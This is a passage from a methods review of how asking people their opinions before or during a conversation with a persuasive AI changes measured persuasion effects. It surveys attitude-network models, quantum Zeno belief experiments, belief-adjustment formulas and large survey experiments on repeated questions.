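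No results from this design appear to have been published. *Unfreezing Opinions* (Smal, Dalege and colleagues, 2024) presented work on the prediction at a conference in September 2024. A month later, *To pretest or not to pretest* (Alexi Vassiliou, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, reported a test of it. Iris Smal's doctoral project, which includes experiments on the effects of earlier questions, runs until October 2027, according to her profile at the graduate school IOPS (*Iris Smal*).

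Researchers have tested other parts of the theory, with mixed results. In *A Network Perspective on Attitude Strength*, Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues (2017) analyzed what 18,795 Americans thought of presidential candidates in surveys from 1980 to 2012. People more interested in politics had more tightly connected attitudes, and more tightly connected attitudes were more stable and better predicted how people voted. This supports the idea that links hold attitudes in place, but the evidence is correlational because no one was randomly assigned to pay more attention to politics.

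*An Analysis of the Scientific Status and Limitations*, by Van Dessel, De Houwer and colleagues, reports a less favorable result for the broader theory behind the model. They used a website's data on 190 pairs of concepts, such as Democrats and Republicans, where visitors had rated both their gut feelings and their actual feelings on reflection. The theory predicts that ratings will be slightly more extreme on reflection, but they were slightly less extreme. The difference was tiny, and visitors only described their gut feelings without having to answer quickly, so this is a weak test. Van Dessel and colleagues also object that the model's nodes have no content. One damning fact about a person can outweigh many pleasant ones, which is hard to represent with nodes that are only on or off.

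The model also can't easily explain a moderate view that has become fixed, because the attention that makes a network hard to change pushes it toward one end of the scale. If an earlier question made people harder to persuade but their ratings stayed near the middle, clarity, commitment or consistency would explain this better.

### Weak and mixed opinions

An earlier question might also make people easier to persuade. Someone who has never thought about car bans may rate one at 45, notice that she has no reason for the number, and listen more closely when an AI offers some. Researchers call this sensitization. It can also happen in the Ising model, because a network that gets almost no attention barely responds to information. In the table, raising attention from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the movement from 4 points to 14. By raising attention, a first question could therefore make one person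 easier to persuade and another harder.

Greater certainty can also make an attitude easier to change. In *A New Look at the Consequences of Attitude Certainty*, Rucker, Tormala and Clarkson (2008) report three experiments in which making people more certain increased resistance among those whose attitudes were one-sided and reduced it among those who were torn. If Ruth likes the idea of clean air but worries about deliveries, repeated questions may make her surer that she is torn, which would give her good reason to hear more.

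Weak opinions don't always stay open to change, though. In three experiments reported in *The Effects of Dissimulation on the Accessibility and Predictive Power of Weakly Held Attitudes*, Johar and Sengupta found that even lying about such an attitude strengthened the real one. They measured strength by how easily the attitude came to mind and how well it predicted behavior, so a good argument might still have changed it.

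Freezing is therefore more likely among people who care about an issue and lean clearly one way, such as a parent who has already decided against a vaccine. It is most likely if they aren't thinking about the issue when the study begins, because the beliefs of someone already absorbed in it are largely frozen before anyone asks. Sensitization is more likely when the issue is an unfamiliar local policy, or a familiar one on which people see good points on both sides.

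Researchers cannot reliably tell from a study's broad subject which effect to expect. *Involvement as a Polarizing Factor?* (Hoffstadt, Smal et al., 2025) tested the model's predictions about involvement in five large surveys covering 79 countries. The predictions held for COVID-19 vaccines. For general political orientation and attitudes toward the European Union, involvement had either no effect or a pattern that contradicted the model. Measuring each participant's involvement would be a better guide, but asking about it just before the conversation could raise attention too.

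## How judgments made along the way change the response to new evidence

Ruth hears the AI's case for the car ban in four messages, and under turn-by-turn elicitation she rates the ban after each one. Psychologists have long studied a similar arrangement. They present evidence in pieces and ask everyone for a final judgment, but ask only some people for judgments along the way. Everyone sees the same evidence, so a systematic difference in the final judgments must come from the earlier questions. None of the experiments in this section involved AI. The evidence consisted of facts, numbers or moving dots, and nobody argued with the participants.

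### A murder suspect and twelve pieces of evidence

*Zeno's paradox in decision making* (Yearsley and Pothos, 2016) reports the experiment most like turn-by-turn elicitation. Participants read about a murder charge against Smith, whose flatmate, Dixon, had died of an overdose of sleeping pills. The prosecution claimed that Smith had slipped the pills into Dixon's drink, and the defense claimed that Dixon had taken them deliberately. Participants first said whether they thought Smith was guilty or innocent.

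They then read twelve pieces of evidence, all from the prosecution and all weak on their own. For example, Dixon had recently won a promotion, and Smith had a previous conviction for assault. One group read all twelve before judging Smith again. The other five judged him after every six, four, three or two pieces, or after each one. Each time, participants justified their answer in writing and then saw a screen reminding them of it.

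Yearsley and Pothos ran the experiment twice, recruiting 450 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 581 through a similar site, CrowdFlower. In the first sample, 95 percent initially judged Smith innocent, as did 89 percent in the second. They analyzed only these people, excluding a few who had not paid attention, which left samples of 425 and 516.

The outcome was the share of people who answered "innocent" at every judgment. Anyone who switched to "guilty" counted as having changed, even if they later switched back, so people who judged twelve times had twelve chances to drop out of this share, including by mistake. If judging had no influence, the share could only stay level or fall as the number of judgments rose. In the first sample it generally rose, with a dip in the group that judged after every piece of evidence. In the second sample, one extra judgment halfway through lowered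 the share, but it rose again with more frequent judgments.

In the first sample, about half of the people who judged only before and after the evidence, as in a pre-post design, changed their minds. The experiment had no group that answered only at the end, so it bears only on the effect of adding more questions after an initial one.

### A belief as the hand of a dial

Yearsley and Pothos had predicted the slowdown from quantum probability, the rules physicists developed to calculate probabilities for particles. They use these rules because, under them, answering a question changes the state of mind that the answer is about. They do not assume that the brain works like a quantum device.

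One can picture the belief as the hand of a dial, which points straight up when a person is sure that Smith is innocent and 90 degrees to the right when she is sure that he is guilty. Each piece of evidence turns the hand a little to the right. When someone asks for a verdict, the chance that she answers "innocent" is the squared cosine of the hand's angle from vertical, which is 50 percent at 45 degrees. The hand then jumps to the answer she gave. If she says "innocent" at 45 degrees, the hand returns to the top, and the next evidence turns it from there.

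Suppose the twelve pieces of evidence would turn the hand 45 degrees in total, and she judges N times at equal intervals. Then:

chance of answering "innocent" every time = [cos²(45° / N)]^N

A single judgment gives her a 50 percent chance of switching. With two judgments, the hand turns only 22.5 degrees before each, and the chance of switching is about 15 percent each time, so she has a 73 percent chance of never switching. More judgments make switching less likely because halving a small turn cuts the chance of switching at each judgment to about a quarter but only doubles the number of judgments. If the questions came continuously, she would never change her mind. Physicists call the equivalent prediction for particles the quantum Zeno effect, after Zeno's paradox about an arrow that seems unable to move.

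The full model allows for people sometimes giving an answer that doesn't match their belief, which happened at an estimated 3 percent of judgments in the first sample. It also assumes that each new piece of evidence has less effect than the one before, but that the first piece after a judgment counts in full. Yearsley and Pothos estimated these quantities from each group's first judgment after seeing evidence, then used them unchanged to predict the later judgments. They compared the quantum model with a Bayesian one that had the same error rate and the same estimates of evidence strength, but in which judging did not change the belief.

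The table gives the predicted chance of answering "innocent" every time. The last two columns come from entering the estimates for the first sample into the two models' formulas, so they are not measured shares.

| Judgments after the evidence began | Simple dial | Full quantum model | Model in which judging changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 51% | 51% |
| 2 | 73% | 55% | 49% |
| 3 | 81% | 61% | 47% |
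| 4 | 86% | 64% | 46% |
| 6 | 90% | 66% | 43% |
| 12 | 95% | 61% | 36% |

The results followed the quantum model much more closely. By Yearsley and Pothos's calculation in *Intermediate Judgments Inhibit Belief Updating* (2016), a shorter account of the first sample, the data favored the quantum model by a Bayes factor of 340,000 to 1. The dip in the second sample also fits the model. Evidence in that sample began to lose force after about six pieces, and a judgment at the halfway point restored the force of the second half. So although the model is built around judgments slowing changes of mind, it also shows how one well-timed question can speed them up.

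The Bayes factor makes the case look stronger than it is. It depends on how closely each model's curve matched the averages of only six groups. Each group had between 64 and 95 people, so a share near 50 percent has a margin of error of 10 to 12 points. A rise from 51 to 66 percent between two groups of that size could still be chance, but a share near 61 percent is clearly incompatible with a prediction of 36 percent. The data are therefore stronger evidence against the Bayesian model than for a slowdown.

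The steep decline that model predicts also comes almost entirely from its assumption that every judgment carries a fresh 3 percent risk of a slip. People who had just seen a reminder of their last answer may have slipped less often. Without repeated slips, the model would have predicted a nearly level share of about 51 percent, and the comparison between the models would have been much closer.

### Explanations without quantum probability

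Participants may simply have remembered their last answer and stuck to it, out of commitment or a wish to look consistent. Yearsley and Pothos accept that a model with such a memory could reproduce their results. To match the quantum predictions exactly, though, the memory of saying "innocent" would have to cancel all the earlier evidence, and a nearly certain belief would have to be especially hard to shift. They thought a model with both features might just be the quantum model redescribed. But a simpler explanation only has to fit the data, not the quantum predictions, and many different curves could fit six noisy averages.

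Anchoring is another possible explanation. People who make a series of estimates often start from the last one and adjust it too little. Someone who has just called Smith innocent would start from that judgment and change it only slightly, whether or not she cared about consistency.

The way the evidence arrived could also explain the slowdown, even if earlier answers had no effect. The researchers told participants that each piece would probably be weak or circumstantial. Someone who judges after every piece can reasonably decide that Dixon's promotion doesn't show that Smith is a murderer, then decide the same about Dixon's savings and each of the other pieces, while someone who judges only once has to explain away all twelve together. If so, the slowdown should be smaller when each message is strong enough to change someone's mind by itself.

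The experiment can't separate these explanations, because everyone who made extra judgments also wrote extra justifications and saw extra reminders. Participants could also answer only "innocent" or "guilty," so a person who was slowly becoming suspicious had to keep answering "innocent" until she was ready to switch. Ruth, by contrast, can move her slider from 45 to 50, which records her doubt and gives her a new starting point closer to the AI's position.

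The second sample was a replication by the same researchers with the same materials. *The dynamical quantum Zeno effect in quantum decision theory* (2020) developed the mathematics further, using their experiment as its example. The nearest test with a different task is in *Markov versus quantum dynamic models of belief change during evidence monitoring* (Busemeyer, Kvam and Pleskac, 2019). Participants watched some evidence, rated a probability, watched more evidence and rated it again. In a quantum model, the first rating interferes with the second. It does not in a Markov model, where belief drifts between levels whether or not anyone asks about it. Busemeyer and colleagues concluded that an accurate account needed features of both models.

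Other supposed signs of quantum thinking also have ordinary explanations. People's answers to two questions can depend on which comes first, and *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021) reproduces this with a Bayesian model in which respondents believe that the two answers are related. The model has fewer adjustable parameters than the quantum version. This experiment doesn't settle whether repeated questions slow changes in people's beliefs when nobody asks for justifications or reminds them of their answers, which matters more for AI studies than which model is right.

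### How a choice changes the weight of later evidence

Experiments with numbers and dots show more precisely how an early judgment affects the response to later evidence, because the researchers know the right answer. In *Decisions reduce sensitivity to subsequent information*, Bronfman and colleagues (2015) showed people eight numbers in quick succession, then eight more, and asked for the average of all sixteen. On some trials, participants had to say halfway through whether the average so far was above or below 50. On others, they just pressed the space bar to continue. The experiment therefore compares judging midway with making no judgment until the end, a comparison the murder experiment lacks.

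After a choice, the second set of numbers had less influence on the final estimate. In a second experiment, which used visual evidence, making a choice also made people less likely to revise their decision. Bronfman and colleagues' modeling favored the explanation that a choice makes people less sensitive to all later evidence, so that it counts for a smaller fraction of its value, over the explanation that a choice merely pushes the running estimate toward the chosen side.

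The loss depends on whether the new evidence agrees with the earlier judgment. In *Confirmation Bias through Selective Overweighting of Choice-Consistent Evidence*, Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2018) had ten people watch two clouds of moving dots and estimate the average direction across both. After the first cloud, participants usually had to say whether the dots were moving clockwise or counterclockwise from a reference line. The second cloud had more influence on the final estimate when it agreed with that choice than when it disagreed. The researchers found the same pattern when they reanalyzed the number experiment, which had 21 participants.

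Because participants sometimes chose wrongly, Talluri and colleagues could separate the effect of what people had chosen from the effect of what they had seen. The second cloud's influence depended more on whether it agreed with people's choice than on whether it agreed with the first cloud. If the first cloud had simply primed people to see more of the same, their choice would not have mattered. A later brain-imaging study, *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, found no sign that the brain registers contrary evidence less precisely. The bias arose when people used that evidence to make their next judgment.

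*Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence* (Talluri, Urai and colleagues, 2021) reanalyzed both experiments, comparing trials with a midway choice to trials with a plain button press. On button-press trials, the second half of the evidence influenced people's final estimates more than the first half did, but on choice trials the first half had more influence. The combined weight of the two halves was almost the same in both conditions, so people who made a choice seem to have shifted attention from later to earlier evidence without becoming less responsive overall.

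Bronfman and colleagues found that making a choice worsened people's estimates of the average, while the 2021 reanalysis found overall accuracy about the same. In that reanalysis, the people whose sensitivity dropped most after a choice also tended to favor evidence that agreed with their choice the most.

If attention to arguments shifts in the same way, a question after the first message in a persuasion experiment would give that message more weight and later ones less. This would raise the measured effect if the AI opened with its strongest argument, lower it if the AI saved that argument for last, and make little difference if the messages were equally strong.

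Because of the preference for agreeing evidence, frequent questions could also reduce the AI's influence on people it hasn't yet won over and increase its influence on those it has. When Ruth rates the ban at 45, she has placed herself slightly on the opposing side, so the next argument for the ban contradicts her answer and she may give it less weight. If the first message moves her to 55, later messages agree with her latest answer and she may give them more weight.

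Applying the dot experiment's results to opinions is a large extrapolation. Participants completed about 2,000 trials each, had seconds to decide, and had no personal stake in the direction of the dots. They also had to choose between two options, and a slider rating may not commit people to a side in the same way.

### Judging step by step or at the end

The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn wrote down a general account of such effects in 1992. In their belief-adjustment model, as Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues explain in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, people who estimate a probability after each piece of information start from their current position and adjust it according to how strongly the new piece supports or contradicts it. In symbols:

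S_k = S_(k−1) + w_k × [s(x_k) − R]

S_k is the person's belief after the kth message, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and S_(k−1) is her belief before it. s(x_k) is how strong she finds the message, and R is the point she compares that strength with. If she judges whether the message counts for or against the claim, R is 0 and strengths run from −1 to +1. If she instead treats the message as an estimate of the right answer, R is her current belief, S_(k−1).

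The weight w_k depends on how far the belief can still move. For a supporting message, w_k is the distance to the top of the scale, 1 − S_(k−1), multiplied by the person's sensitivity to supporting evidence. For an opposing message, w_k is the distance to the bottom, S_(k−1), multiplied by their sensitivity to opposing evidence. Each sensitivity ranges from 0, for someone who ignores such evidence, to 1.

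Suppose Ruth starts at 0.5 with full sensitivity and R = 0, and the AI sends three supporting messages, each with a strength of 0.3. If she judges after every message, her belief goes through these steps:

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.755

0.755 + 0.245 × 0.3 = 0.829 (rounded)

Each message closes 30 percent of the remaining distance to 1. In the model, if she judges only at the end, she combines the messages into one overall impression and adjusts once from her starting point of 0.5. If she averages the three strengths, the impression is 0.3 and she ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, the same as after a single message. If she adds them, the impression is 0.9 and she ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95.

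On a 100-point scale, judging step by step therefore leaves Ruth 18 points higher than averaging would and 12 points lower than adding would. Hogarth and Einhorn suggested that the overall impression might be a weighted average, which would make step-by-step judgment more persuasive. They also expected people to update as they go when the evidence is long or complex, even if nobody asks them to, because it is hard to keep it all in mind until the end. Ruth would then reach 0.829 under either schedule, and the questions would only record updating that was already happening. A chatbot's paragraphs about traffic and air quality are probably closer to that situation than a short list of facts is.

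Averaging also changes the effect of a weak argument. Suppose two messages have a strength of 0.5 and a third has a strength of 0.1. Someone who judges step by step goes from 0.875 after the second message to about 0.89 after the third. Someone who averages at the end reaches 0.75 with the first two messages but only 0.68 with all three, because the weak message lowers the average. An AI that pads its argument with weak points might therefore look more persuasive in a study that measures beliefs at every turn than in one that measures them only at the end.

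### One message for and one against

When all the messages point the same way and R is 0, their order makes no difference in the model. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applied this prediction to auditors, who have to revise their opinion of a company's accounts as evidence comes in. Order matters when the evidence is mixed. An example is one supporting message of strength 0.3 and one opposing message of strength −0.3, again starting from 0.5 with full sensitivity.

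| Order of messages | After the first | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| For, then against | 0.65 | 0.455 |
| Against, then for | 0.35 | 0.545 |

The two messages are equally strong, but the later one has more effect on the final belief. In *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) explain this as a contrast effect, in which the higher a belief is, the more an opposing message lowers it and the less a supporting message raises it. The opposing message lowers Ruth's belief by 15 points when it starts at 0.5, and by 19.5 points when the supporting message has already raised it to 0.65.

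If she judges only at the end and averages the strengths of the two messages with equal weight, they cancel and she stays at 0.5 in either order. If she still judges only at the end but gives the first message two thirds of the weight because it makes the stronger impression, she ends at 0.55 when the supporting message comes first and at 0.45 when it comes second. So changing when she is asked for her judgment can reverse which message has the advantage.

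Experiments support the prediction for mixed evidence. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found that later items had more influence than earlier ones, and that this advantage grew when the items differed more in strength. This advantage remained after participants received training to help them understand the task.

A conversation with a persuasive AI often contains mixed evidence even though the AI argues for only one side. Ruth objects that shops need deliveries, and the AI answers her. If she gives a rating after each of the AI's messages, its reply is always the last thing she has read, so judging step by step would give that reply more weight. By the table's figures, an objection followed by an equally strong reply leaves her at 0.545, compared with 0.5 if she had weighed both together at the end. A rating taken after her own message would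 come just after she had reminded herself of the deliveries.

The contrast effect doesn't fit easily with the idea that a stated belief becomes resistant. In the model, an opposing message with a strength of −0.3 lowers a belief of 0.9 by 0.27 but a belief of 0.5 by only 0.15. A researcher can still model someone at 0.9 who barely moves by assigning her a low sensitivity to opposing evidence, but then the prediction comes from that choice rather than from the formula alone.

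The model also assumes that earlier messages affect her next adjustment only through her current belief. Two people at 0.65 with the same sensitivities should react identically to the next message, even if one got there through a single strong argument and the other through ten weak ones. In a working paper on how people update from a series of signals, Sarnoff found that participants processed the signals in aggregate, so their current belief did not fully determine their next adjustment. If people process arguments the same way, those who answer after every message may still weigh the conversation as a whole, and the gap between the two schedules would be smaller than the formula implies.

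### Which way the measured effect moves

In the invented example with three supporting messages, a control group that hears nothing about cars stays at 0.5, so the treatment effect is the persuasive group's final belief minus 0.5. The table shows the design effect of asking at every turn, under three assumptions about how people handle the messages when they are asked only at the end. The last column assumes that the first answer also lowers people's sensitivity to the second and third messages by a fifth, which reduces the persuasive group's final belief from 0.829 to 0.798.

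| What people do when asked only at the end | Treatment effect, post-only | Design effect of asking at every turn | Same, if answering also lowers sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the messages | 15 points | +18 | +15 |
| Update silently as they read | 33 points | 0 | −3 |
| Add the messages up | 45 points | −12 | −15 |

Theory therefore doesn't determine the direction of the distortion. Asking the same questions alongside the same three messages can more than double the measured effect, leave it unchanged or cut it by a third.

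The direction of the distortion depends first on how people would have combined the messages without the questions, which depends on how long and complicated the messages are. It also depends on whether all the evidence favors one side and, if it doesn't, on who spoke last before each rating. Where the AI puts its best argument and which side people's early answers favor also matter.

The form of the question could matter as much as any of these factors. The murder experiment used a forced choice, a written justification and a reminder of the last answer. These give people more reasons to keep their earlier judgment than a slider with no reminder does.

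## How much one earlier question changes later answers and measured effects

In most of the laboratory experiments, people answered several times before researchers looked for a change. Researchers studying AI persuasion more often ask once before the conversation and once after it, so the effect of a single earlier question matters more in their studies. Researchers in public health and political science have measured that effect with far more people than the laboratory experiments had. Their participants received letters, questionnaires or short messages in an online survey, and none of the studies involved AI.

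### Asking without persuading

Asking people about a behavior can change what they do, which researchers call the question-behavior effect. Someone who has just told a researcher she intends to get a flu shot may be more likely to book one. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) pooled 43 randomized studies with about 104,000 people, comparing those who answered questions with those who did not. Answering questions raised healthy behavior by an average of 0.06 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.02 to 0.09). If half of a group would have booked a flu shot anyway, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 53 percent.

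Even this small figure may be too high. Studies that find no effect are harder to publish, and Miles and colleagues found signs that some were missing. The average effect was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero, in the six studies whose researchers had registered a plan in advance, and 0.09 in the other 37. Registering a plan makes it harder to rework a disappointing result. However, two thirds of the people in the registered studies came from one study of bowel cancer screening, so the difference may partly reflect that subject.

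*The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* pooled 116 tests in which people said what they intended or expected to do. The average effect on their later behavior was 0.24 standard deviations. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which could mean that small studies with weak results went unpublished. A correction that added 18 hypothetical missing studies reduced the average to 0.15. In a commentary with the same title, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) compared this analysis with an earlier version of Miles and colleagues' review and concluded that the case for using questions to improve public health was limited.

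Surveys that question the same people repeatedly over months or years face a similar problem, called panel conditioning. Taking part in one round may change what people do or say in the next. Researchers can compare returning participants with new recruits, but people who keep taking part also differ from those who drop out, so the comparison mixes the effect of earlier rounds with the effect of dropout. An AI persuasion study that contacts its participants again after a month is a small panel of this kind.

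These figures measure the average effect of asking a question, not whether asking it changes how people respond to persuasion, so none of them is a design effect.

### When a measurement acts like the treatment

In health trials, measuring everyone can shrink a treatment effect. Suppose researchers test a walking program and give every participant a pedometer. Seeing their step counts may encourage people in the control group to walk more too. As *Bias due to MEasurement Reactions In Trials to improve health (MERIT)* explains, the program will then probably look less effective than it is. An early question about land rights could have shrunk the effect of the Kenyan campaign speech in the same way.

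*Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement*, a set of expert recommendations, lists trial features that raise the risk of such bias, including measuring people several times, measuring the outcome soon after the treatment and letting participants know which outcome interests the researchers. An AI study that asks about beliefs after every turn has all three. The list also includes measuring one group differently from the other, which AI studies avoid by measuring both groups on the same schedule. These are judgments about health trials, and they don't indicate how large the distortion would be in a study of persuasion.

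According to *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?*, behavioral scientists introduced control groups about a century ago because they had noticed that an initial test could change people. Researchers use a Solomon four-group design to check whether the initial test changes the treatment effect. They call such a change pretest sensitization, whether the test makes people easier or harder to influence.

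A small Solomon study, however, can detect only a very large change. With 200 people in all and answers as spread out as in the earlier examples, the margin of error on the design effect is about 14 points either way.

### Six experiments that found no distortion

Clifford and colleagues tested whether asking twice biases results. They ran six survey experiments, two with students and four with people recruited online, and randomly assigned participants to different designs. The treatment effects did not differ significantly between the designs, and repeating the questions made the estimates much more precise.

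Americans tend to favor government spending on the poor less when a survey calls it "welfare" than when it says "assistance to the poor." In the repeated version of one experiment on this effect, each person rated both wordings on a three-point scale, in random order. Liu and Zhang reanalyzed the answers of 453 people. The word "welfare" lowered support by 0.29 points (standard error 0.07) when they used only each person's first answer, and by 0.28 points (standard error 0.03) when they used both. Researchers would normally need about four times as many people to cut the standard error in half.

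Over the next four years, 83 peer-reviewed studies cited Clifford and colleagues to justify asking twice, according to one count that Liu and Zhang cite.

But finding no significant difference is weak evidence that there was none. The six experiments averaged around 1,300 participants each. In a later experiment on genetically modified organisms, with more than 4,000 people per sample, the standard error of the design effect was about 1.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a third as many people, it would be nearly 3 points, about the same as a one-fifth reduction in that experiment's effect. A single study of that smaller size would miss such a reduction roughly five times in six. Pooling six studies makes it more likely to be detected, but there is still a good chance of missing it.

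### A larger test of the same designs

Jordan and colleagues ran that later experiment as part of an attempt to repeat the comparison on a larger scale. In the summer of 2024, they put six experiments into an online survey of 13,163 American adults. About a third came from AmeriSpeak, a panel that recruits by random sampling. The rest came from Prolific and Lucid, where people sign themselves up. Everyone took part in all six experiments. For each person, two randomly chosen experiments used the post-only design and the other four used repeated questions.

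In three of the experiments, the repeated version was structured like a pre-post AI study, with a short message in place of the conversation. One message said that foreign aid was about 1 percent of the federal budget, and the control group did not get this information. Another said that Democrats tended to favor importing prescription drugs from Canada and Republicans tended to oppose it. The third was the favorable or unfavorable message about genetically modified organisms (GMOs).

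The table gives the treatment effects on a scale from 0 to 100, first for people who answered once and then for people who answered twice. For drug imports, the effect is how much the message widened the gap between Democrats and Republicans.

| Subject of the message | AmeriSpeak | Prolific | Lucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign aid | 8.9 → 6.5 (−26%) | 11.1 → 6.8 (−39%) | 6.3 → 5.6 (−12%) |
| Drug imports | 12.5 → 5.5 (−56%) | 9.6 → 7.2 (−25%) | 11.0 → 7.7 (−30%) |
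| GMOs | 16.2 → 12.9 (−20%) | 18.0 → 16.2 (−10%) | 14.4 → 12.4 (−14%) |

All nine effects were smaller when people answered twice. Only three of the reductions were statistically significant on their own, but nine in the same direction would be unlikely if the earlier question made no difference.

In the other three experiments, the treatment was the wording of the question, so people in the repeated design answered two versions. One experiment asked them to rate "welfare" and "assistance to the poor," another affirmative action for women and for racial minorities, and the third a methadone clinic a quarter of a mile away and one two miles away. Across the three samples, seven of the nine effects shrank. The effect of the clinic's distance grew by 77 percent in the Prolific sample but showed no comparable increase in the other two.

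Across all 18 comparisons, repeated questions reduced the treatment effect by 20.0 percent on average, with a 95 percent interval from 11.5 to 28.5 percent. The reduction was 21 percent in the experiments with messages and 15 percent in the experiments with two wordings. The 15 percent reduction was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but it rose to 23 percent when the clinic result from Prolific was excluded. The reduction did not depend noticeably on how often people took surveys, although the typical AmeriSpeak member had completed two in the previous month and the typical Prolific member at least 30.

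Repeated questions also cut the standard error by a median of 49 percent at the same sample size. The median cut was 58 percent in experiments that compared two wordings and 41 percent in experiments that tested messages, which are the better guide to AI studies. Jordan and colleagues still recommended asking twice in most research because of this gain in precision. An estimate that is somewhat too small but varies less is often closer to the truth than a noisier one without that bias. In their simulation of a modest effect, however, this advantage had disappeared once the sample reached about 1,600 participants.

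Those figures come from their 2025 manuscript. The *American Political Science Review* published the work in 2026 as *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*. The abstract of a revised draft with that title also reports consistent attenuation but recommends repeated questions in "many" applications rather than most. Liu and Zhang, who cite the published article, put the attenuation at roughly 20 percent.

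Liu and Zhang found less consistent results in six papers by other researchers, in which people received two treatments in turn. In three, using data from both rounds gave a smaller average effect than using the first round alone, and in the other three it gave a slightly larger one. Liu and Zhang included only effects that were statistically significant with both rounds combined, which may have left out some of the effects that shrank the most.

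### Spacing the questions and remembering the first answer

Jordan and colleagues randomly varied the distance between the two questions, from none to about 20 survey items, and found that greater distance made the attenuation slightly worse. Each extra item lowered the treatment effect by a further 1.2 to 1.4 percent of its average size. If people stay close to an earlier answer because they remember it, greater distance should have reduced the attenuation by helping them forget.

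Jordan and colleagues considered this small enough to ignore, but ten more items would lower the effect by another 12 to 14 percent if the trend were real and steady. They also saw reason to doubt the trend, because the items in between often belonged to other experiments that asked about something twice. By the end, people may have noticed the pattern and changed how they answered.

People might also have grown tired and paid less attention to later messages. However, *Survey item placement has little effect on data quality or treatment-effect estimates* (2026) found little effect of position in five surveys with 15,159 people, which makes tiredness a less likely explanation.

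The finding shows that a few minutes of unrelated questions don't reliably reduce the attenuation, but memory could still be a cause. Most people finished the whole survey in five to ten minutes, so even the widest gap may have been too short for them to forget their earlier answers. Asking Ruth about the car ban a week before her conversation might still cause less attenuation than asking her just before it.

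In the message experiments, Jordan and colleagues also asked participants, after their second answer, whether their support had risen, fallen or stayed about the same since the first. About 70 percent had given the same answer both times. Of those whose answers had changed, only 39 percent correctly perceived the change, half thought their opinion had stayed the same, and the rest named the wrong direction.

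The attenuation was 54 percent among people who correctly perceived whether and how their answer had changed, and 2 percent among everyone else. This difference fits consistency pressure, since people can match an earlier answer only if they remember it. It is weaker evidence than the gap suggests, because the researchers asked about perceived change after the message, and the message influenced who answered correctly. Treated participants were wrong 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent in the control group.

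An invented example shows how this sorting can produce a similar gap. Suppose 100 people receive a message and 100 do not. The message moves 40 people by 25 points each, so its average effect is 10 points. The earlier question influences no one. Half of the people who moved notice that they did. In both groups, one in five of the people who did not move wrongly believe that they did.

| | Treated people | Average movement, treated | Average movement, control |
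|---|---|---|---|
| Correct about their change | 20 who moved, 48 who did not | 7.4 | 0 |
| Wrong about their change | 20 who moved, 12 who did not | 15.6 | 0 |

A researcher who compared these results with the 10 points from a post-only group would see the effect reduced by 26 percent among people who were correct and increased by 56 percent among those who were wrong. The earlier question caused neither difference. Both arise because people who moved without noticing it ended up in the second group, which raised that group's average movement and lowered the first group's.

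People who keep track of their own answers may also be harder to persuade in the first place. Researchers can't check this against the post-only group, because people who answered once have no earlier answer to recall. Jordan and colleagues therefore called the split only suggestive evidence that memory causes the attenuation. A stronger test would remind a randomly chosen half of the participants of their first answer just before they gave the second.

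### Larger effects when people can revise an answer

McDonald and Hanmer (2023), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, found a difference in the opposite direction. They ran two online experiments with about 2,000 Americans each, one on making Washington, D.C., a state and the other on letting the government negotiate drug prices. In the post-only groups, people read one argument or none and then said whether they favored the policy. In the repeated groups, people gave their opinion before reading anything, after reading one argument, and again after reading an argument for the other side.

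| Argument | Change in support, asked once | Change in support, asked repeatedly | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| D.C. residents pay federal taxes | +5.6 points | +9.5 points | .31 |
| D.C. has had corrupt officials | −2.2 points | −9.2 points | .07 |
| Negotiation could limit access to new drugs | −23 points | −51 points | < .01 |

The argument that negotiation would save people money had little effect in either design, probably because almost everyone already favored it.

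Only the result for the argument about access to new drugs is clear by itself. After reading that argument, 72 percent of people who answered once still favored negotiation, compared with 42 percent of those who answered repeatedly. A politician who saw only the second figure might conclude that one argument could turn most of the public against the policy.

McDonald and Hanmer suggest several reasons why repeated questions might exaggerate persuasion. People without a firm opinion may take a repeated question as an invitation to update their views, and some people like to be agreeable. Respondents may also assume that a survey wouldn't ask for the same information twice, and conclude that the second question is about the argument they have just read. Someone who finds the argument about new drugs convincing would then answer "oppose" to give it credit, even if she still favored negotiation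 overall.

The statehood results fit this last explanation. The researchers found no sign that the order of the arguments mattered, so support among people who read about taxes first would have gone from about 9 points above its starting level to about 9 points below it within minutes. A swing of 19 points looks more like reactions to the latest argument than an opinion that takes both into account. It is also consistent with the belief-adjustment model, in which people who judge step by step give the latest message more weight.

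### Why the two results might differ

The simplest explanation is that McDonald and Hanmer had no comparison group that answered twice without reading anything in between. They measured the repeated groups' movement from their own first answers, so any drift caused by the questions would count as persuasion. Such drift could account for part of the drug result, for which there was only one effective argument. But drift in one direction can't explain the statehood results, because it would have to raise support by 4 points after the argument for statehood and lower it by 7 after the argument against.

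Spacing could also explain the difference in direction, because McDonald and Hanmer put only the arguments between the questions. But Jordan and colleagues also placed many of their repeated questions close together, and the effects there still shrank, though slightly less. Close spacing alone therefore doesn't seem to turn a decrease into an increase.

The studies differed more in the context of their questions. In Jordan and colleagues' survey, the first question about GMOs was one of four on different subjects, and people later read a single message about GMOs. In McDonald and Hanmer's experiments, people answered the same question again after each of two opposing arguments, which made it obvious that the researchers were interested in reactions to the arguments. The same wish to cooperate could lead people to keep their answer steady in the survey and to change it in the experiments.

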